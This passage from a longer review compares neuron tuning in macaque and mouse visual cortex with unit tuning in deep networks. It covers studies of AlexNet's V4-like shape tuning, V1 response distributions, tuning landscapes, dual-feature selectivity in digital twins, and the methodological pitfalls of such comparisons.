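V4 is a stage of the visual cortex that comes after V1 and before the inferotemporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects. Many V4 neurons prefer a certain curvature at a certain place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) looked for the same preference in AlexNet. They ran the network on 362 images of simple shapes (51 outlines at up to eight rotations) that an earlier study had shown to 109 V4 neurons. They tested one copy of every filter, plus all the units in the last three layers, for a total of 22,096 units.

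They described each neuron and unit with a product of two bell curves:

R ∝ exp[−½ ((κ − κ₀) / σκ)²] × exp[−½ ((a − a₀) / σa)²]

Here κ is the curvature of a piece of the outline and a is its angle as seen from the shape's centre. For example, unit 113 in the second layer prefers a sharp point at 135°, the upper left, with an angular width σa of 23°. The formula's predictions correlate with the unit's responses at r = 0.78.

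From the second layer onwards, the median correlation was somewhat higher in AlexNet than in V4. This comparison is unfair to the neurons, because their responses vary from trial to trial and the network's don't. If noise is independent of the stimulus, it lowers a correlation according to

r measured = r true × √(signal variance / total variance)

If 70% of a neuron's measured response is signal, a true correlation of 0.70 would be measured as only 0.59, lower than that of a noiseless unit with 0.65. When Pospisil and colleagues corrected for noise, the median correlation for V4 rose above the median for every AlexNet layer. The best neuron (0.80) and the best units still had similar correlations, and the network covered most of the range they found in V4.

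Two controls show that the formula doesn't fit every set of responses well. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, the correlation fell below 0.07 for 99% of units. In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, about 14% of units exceeded 0.5, but none reached the upper range of the trained network or V4. However, the researchers left out units that responded to far fewer or far more of the shapes than V4 neurons do, so the remaining units already resembled V4 in one respect before the comparison. About 13% of AlexNet's units responded to none of the shapes, and another 7% responded to only one.

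V4 neurons also keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field, but unit 113 does not. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but it responded to different shapes, and the correlation with its responses to centred shapes was near zero. The unit was an oriented-line detector. The photographs that activated it most contained lines at one angle, whether or not the lines belonged to an object's outline. Shapes with a sharp point at the upper left happen to have long edges at that angle, which is why the formula fitted well.

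This tolerance of movement grew steadily with depth, but only the last four layers had a tolerance near or above the median of 39 V4 neurons from another study. An untrained AlexNet has the same convolutions and max pooling, which engineers introduced partly to make networks tolerant of movement. Its units were rarely this tolerant, so training is necessary for this part of the match.

The middle layers gave the most convincing examples. One unit in the fifth layer responded to the upward points of wolves' ears and church steeples, and another responded most to the rounded tops of white dogs' heads. In the last layers, drawn shapes accounted for less of the units' responses. Among the ten most V4-like units in each layer, the best photograph activated units about twice as strongly as the best shape in layers two to four, and more than eight times as strongly in the final layer. Outline can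 therefore only be part of what drives the final layer's units.

The researchers also searched, without using the formula, for the single AlexNet unit that best predicted each V4 neuron, and tested it on held-out data. The unit predicted 53 neurons better and the formula 56, but the difference was significant for only 21 neurons, 11 favouring the formula and 10 the unit. After removing the part of each neuron's response that the formula explained, they found that the best unit's median correlation with the remainder was 0.29, compared with 0.47 between the formula and the full response. The unit and the formula therefore seem to explain much the same part of a neuron's response. A correlation of 0.47 corresponds to 22% of the variance. Noise lowers that figure, but much of V4's behaviour probably remains unexplained by either.

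### Matching distributions in V1

In *Multi-scale hierarchical neural network models that bridge from single neurons in the primate primary visual cortex to object recognition behavior* (2021), Marques, Schrimpf and DiCarlo repeated classic V1 experiments on the units of hundreds of networks. They measured 22 response properties, including orientation bandwidth, preferred stripe spacing and suppression by large gratings, and compared the distribution of each with one from published macaque recordings.

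The score for a property depends on the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for neurons and units. If 30% of neurons but 50% of units have a bandwidth below 20°, and the gap is no larger at any other bandwidth, the largest gap is 0.2. In some networks, the distributions approximately matched those of macaque V1. Networks whose units were more like V1 neurons were also more similar to people in which objects they recognised and which they confused.

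The link with behaviour is a correlation across networks, so a change in design or training could improve both scores without one causing the other. Because the method scores each property separately, it can also miss the mismatched pairs described above. In the simulations by Mazurek and colleagues, noise gave an untuned cell a high orientation selectivity index, so a distribution from noisy recordings may contain selectivity that a faithful but noiseless network would lack.

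### Tuning curves as slices of a landscape

Pospisil and colleagues used shapes that vary in two properties, and Marques and colleagues used gratings that vary in a few more, but a neuron has a response to every possible image. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) treat this response as a surface over the space of all images, which they call a *tuning landscape*. A classic tuning curve is one slice through this surface.

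Wang and Ponce used an image generator with 4,096 input numbers to study tuning in monkeys' visual cortex. While recording from a site there, they used its firing rate to search for the picture that excited it most. They then showed the animal a grid of pictures in all directions from that peak. The neurons had smooth, bell-shaped tuning over a wide range of image changes, and Wang and Ponce suggest that a visual neuron signals how far an image is from its preferred one.

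Some of this smoothness is guaranteed, because any smooth function falls in every direction close to its highest point, and the experimenters had centred the map on that point. The shape of the landscape further out is more informative. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, drew contour lines on 90 such maps from V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex. Moving down from the peak of each map, they found the lowest level at which the contour was still a single closed loop. The contour stays a single loop far down an isolated hill, but stops being one near the top if the landscape has several peaks.

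Isolated hills were common in the inferotemporal cortex, and irregular landscapes were common in V1. The rank correlation between the level and the area's place in the visual hierarchy was −0.57. Across about 9,500 maps from network units, the rank correlation between the level and depth in the network was −0.59. This trend could appear in both brains and networks without individual units matching individual neurons.

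A contour also shows which changes leave the response the same. For one inferotemporal neuron, the contour at 80% of the maximum response was a loop through pictures of a round object in every hue, so the neuron's tuning curve for hue would be flat along that path.

In a network, the search can go beyond the area around one peak. Wang and Ponce took 60 units from each of six layers of ResNet50, an image classifier, and looked for pictures anywhere in the generator's range that produced a chosen activation. In the second-to-last layer, the hills were nearly round, with the largest image change that produced a given fall in activation only 1.8 times the smallest, a much lower ratio than in the middle layers. But the landscape as a whole had several separate peaks, so a unit like this has more than one preferred picture, which a map around a single peak can't show. The neurons might also have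 peaks outside their maps.

The choice of image generator also matters. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) compared generators that emphasise texture with ones that emphasise object structure. V1 and V4 aligned more strongly with the texture-based images, whereas many neurons in the posterior inferotemporal cortex responded equally well to the best images of either kind. Wang and Ponce conclude that these inferotemporal neurons respond to local patterns found in both kinds of image rather than to whole objects.

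### Neurons with a preferred and an anti-preferred feature

All of these studies focus mainly on what excites a neuron, but Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) also studied what silences it in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while macaques viewed thousands of photographs. Because an animal can't view a million pictures in an experiment, they built *digital twins*, networks trained to predict the responses of particular neurons. Each twin used layers from an image classifier and a separate output for each neuron. They kept the neurons whose average responses to new images had a correlation above 0.4 with the predictions, which left 443 in V1 but only 205 in V4.

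They then computed every neuron's predicted response to 1.2 million photographs. Some neurons responded strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. The others had graded responses. Their firing rate on a grey screen was higher than the first group's, and photographs raised or lowered it. The researchers classed a neuron as graded if the skewness of its responses, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is, was below 2. This put 315 of the V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82%) in the graded group. The neurons' skewness values have no gap at 2, so these percentages depend on the cut-off.

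For the graded neurons, the least activating images were as coherent as the most activating ones. A V4 neuron might be excited by one kind of curved contour and suppressed by a particular texture. All 168 graded V4 neurons and 281 of the 315 in V1 had least activating images that resembled one another more than random images did, by a similarity measure based on human judgements. The researchers saw no consistent relation between the exciting and suppressing features, and one wasn't simply the opposite of the other.

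Textbook models don't produce this pattern. The researchers simulated a *simple cell*, which responds to stripes at one angle and position, and a *complex cell*, which tolerates changes in position. The simple cell's least activating images had stripes at the same angle with light and dark swapped, while the complex cell's least activating images had nothing in common.

These results depend on predictions, so the researchers checked them against recordings. In the graded neurons, the test image that the twin ranked lowest usually produced a response below the grey-screen baseline. For V4, a second twin with a different design, trained from scratch on the recordings, also placed the selected images at the two extremes. Graded neurons in mouse visual cortex also had exciting and suppressing features.

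The evidence for a smooth scale between the two features is weaker. For each V4 neuron, the researchers measured how similar 200,000 images were to its most and least activating images. They then fitted a linear function of these two similarities to the neuron's predicted responses. In graded neurons, this explained 23% of the variance on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced the most and least activating ones. Both features therefore matter, and the response changes gradually between them, but most of the variation comes from something else or from properties the similarity measure doesn't capture.

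The baseline is another difficulty. The researchers measured it while the screen was grey, just before each series of 15 images, then showed each image for 120 milliseconds without gaps. Firing below the baseline could partly be an after-effect of earlier images. Such an after-effect wouldn't easily explain why particular features reliably produce the lowest responses, but it could change how many responses count as suppressed.

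### What a ReLU unit leaves out

A neuron can signal suppression only if it is already firing. The table compares a neuron that fires 10 spikes per second at rest with ReLU units whose activation is zero at rest. The drive is negative when the suppressing feature is present and positive when the exciting feature is present.

| Drive | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with a baseline of 10 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
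| ReLU unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| ReLU unit with opposite weights | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First ReLU unit minus the second | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

A single ReLU unit gives the next layer the same output for the suppressing feature as for a neutral image. A second unit with opposite weights can recover the difference. Alternatively, a constant of 10 would give a single ReLU unit the same curve as the neuron, so suppression could lower its output to zero. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that two-sided tuning lets the brain represent the same number of features with fewer neurons, though firing at rest uses energy.

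The pre-activations of trained units can lie well below this working range. For the curve detector 3b:379, the pre-activation is usually far below zero, and curves at the wrong orientation lower it further, but the ReLU turns all of these negative values into zero.

Where in a unit the researcher measures tuning therefore matters. Pospisil and colleagues compared V4 with AlexNet's values before the ReLU, which can be negative, unlike a firing rate. The fits tended to be worse at later steps within each layer, including after the ReLU, so part of the V4-like tuning is in values that AlexNet computes but doesn't pass on. Units in gated language models can have negative activations, so they don't lose the lower side of their tuning curves in this way.

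### Eight twins of the mouse visual cortex

Lima and colleagues tested whether digital twins that predict neurons well also have hidden units tuned like neurons. They trained eight twins on recordings from the V1 of three freely moving mice. Each twin had a different visual part, which reduced a video frame to 108 numbers. All eight used the same training data, the same objective and the same part for combining frames over time.

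The average correlation between each twin's predicted responses and the recorded ones ranged from 0.39 to 0.53, but some pairs of twins had almost the same score. The table shows two of these pairs and how well a linear probe could read the orientation and contrast of artificial stimuli from their hidden activations. Guessing would give 12.5% for orientation and 0.5 for contrast.

| Visual part | Prediction of neurons | Orientation, accuracy | Contrast detection score |
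|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.527 | 78% | 0.91 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 61% | 0.91 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 41% | 0.87 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 60% | 0.79 |

The differences in orientation are large, but each twin's accuracy is an average over only three training runs, and SqueezeNet's runs varied by about 9 percentage points. Across all eight twins, those with better prediction also tended to have better readout (r = 0.79 for orientation and 0.88 for contrast). Prediction accuracy is therefore a partial guide to what a twin represents, since two twins with the same prediction accuracy can still represent different things.

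The tuning of the 108 outputs, including their orientation selectivity and C50, also varied between designs. Their average orientation selectivity was 0.30 on the index L from the section on measurement, which is roughly compatible with mouse V1. The researchers first subtracted each unit's lowest response, because the outputs can be negative. This raises the index, from 0.40 to 0.67 in the earlier example with activations of 10, 4, 2 and 4, so a fair comparison must treat units and neurons in the same way.

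Twins with a higher average C50 were better at contrast detection (r = 0.83), even though a lower C50 usually means that a unit responds to fainter patterns. The probe used activity from a later stage than the one where the researchers measured C50, and with only eight designs, the correlation may reflect some other difference between the designs.

Differences in single-unit tuning may also not affect a twin's predictions. Suppose one twin has a unit A that varies with orientation and a unit B that varies with contrast. Another twin could instead have the units A + B and A − B, which each vary with both orientation and contrast. The next stage takes weighted sums, so it can recover A and B and produce the same predictions. Most of the eight visual parts end in plain weighted sums, and training doesn't favour one mixture over the other.

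This can't explain the differences in the table, because a linear probe can undo the mixing too. For outputs of this kind, linear probe results are better evidence about the representation than the tuning of single units. The hidden units' curves also don't show how the twins' predicted neurons are tuned. Two twins could predict very similar orientation tuning for a mouse's neurons even if their own hidden units had quite different curves.

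### Noise, time and the choice of units

Correcting for noise makes average scores fairer, but noise also affects which tuning curves are useful to a brain. A network without noise doesn't face the same constraint, so its tuning curves may differ from the brain's even if both solve the same problem.

Neurons also adapt. After a few seconds of a strong pattern, a V1 cell typically needs more contrast to give the same response. An ordinary image network gives the same response to an image whatever came before it. Anyone comparing the two has to choose which state of adaptation to use for the neuron, and averaging over random sequences mixes many states.

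A neuron's response unfolds over time, whereas a unit in such a network has one activation per image, so the experimenter has to choose a time window over which to measure the neuron's response. Karantzas and colleagues counted spikes from 40 to 160 milliseconds after an image appeared in V1 and from 60 to 160 milliseconds in V4, while Wang and Ponce averaged from 50 to 200 milliseconds. If a neuron's tuning changes within the window, the measured curve mixes the different tunings and may not match the neuron's tuning at any one moment. The twins in Lima and colleagues' study include some history, but only five video frames, or about a quarter of a second.

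The match may also depend on the animal's state. *Analysis based on neural representation of natural object surfaces* found that AlexNet's layers from the second onwards mostly correlated better with V4 than with the inferotemporal cortex. An earlier study had found that AlexNet agreed with the inferotemporal cortex better than other models did. The later paper suggests that the difference may arise because its monkeys were under analgesia, while the earlier study's were awake.

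Researchers must also choose what part of a network to compare with a neuron. A neuron sends spikes to other cells and a ReLU unit passes on its activation, so comparing them one by one makes sense. In a layer without a nonlinearity, the outputs are interchangeable mixtures, so a direction in the layer's activation space is a better counterpart. But there are infinitely many directions, and a good match is weaker evidence when researchers have more freedom to choose among them. Sparse autoencoders narrow the choice, though the size of the dictionary affects how broad or narrow their features are.

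### Shared solutions or shared methods?

AlexNet and the macaque visual system differ in both experience and design. As Pospisil and colleagues point out, their macaques never saw AlexNet's training photographs and had probably never seen most of the objects in them. AlexNet has no eye movements, no feedback from higher areas and no spikes, and its training did not include information about where the outlines of objects were. If such different systems develop similar tuning for outlines, a plausible reason is that outlines are useful for many visual tasks and that the statistics of images favour this way of representing them. The untrained network supports this explanation, since it has the same architecture and was shown the same test shapes but matched V4 much less well.

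Shared methods could explain much of the similarity. Experimenters show both systems the same small set of stimuli and summarise the responses with the same formula, so they miss any difference that the stimuli don't reveal or the formula doesn't capture. Unit 113, for example, passed the shape test but was responding to lines. The landscape studies found the peaks of both neurons and units by optimising images from a generator, which would make both maps look like hills near the centre. Learning also can't be the common cause when an untrained network shows the same tuning, as with the number units that resemble monkeys' number neurons.

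This second explanation is a particular concern for digital twins. Many of them start from a classifier trained on photographs, so if a twin's predicted neurons resemble a classifier's units, the resemblance may come from that starting point. Karantzas and colleagues trained a V4 twin from scratch using only recordings, which avoids this problem for the most and least activating images.

For outline tuning, the evidence favours a solution shared by V4 and AlexNet's middle layers. Training improved the match, the tuning persisted when the shapes moved, and the photographs that activated the units also showed outlines. But the experiment didn't test other properties of V4 neurons, such as their tolerance to changes in size and their weaker response to apparent contours that arise only because one object partly hides another. A network that had only learned to detect curved edges could pass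 the shape test without responding less to these contours.
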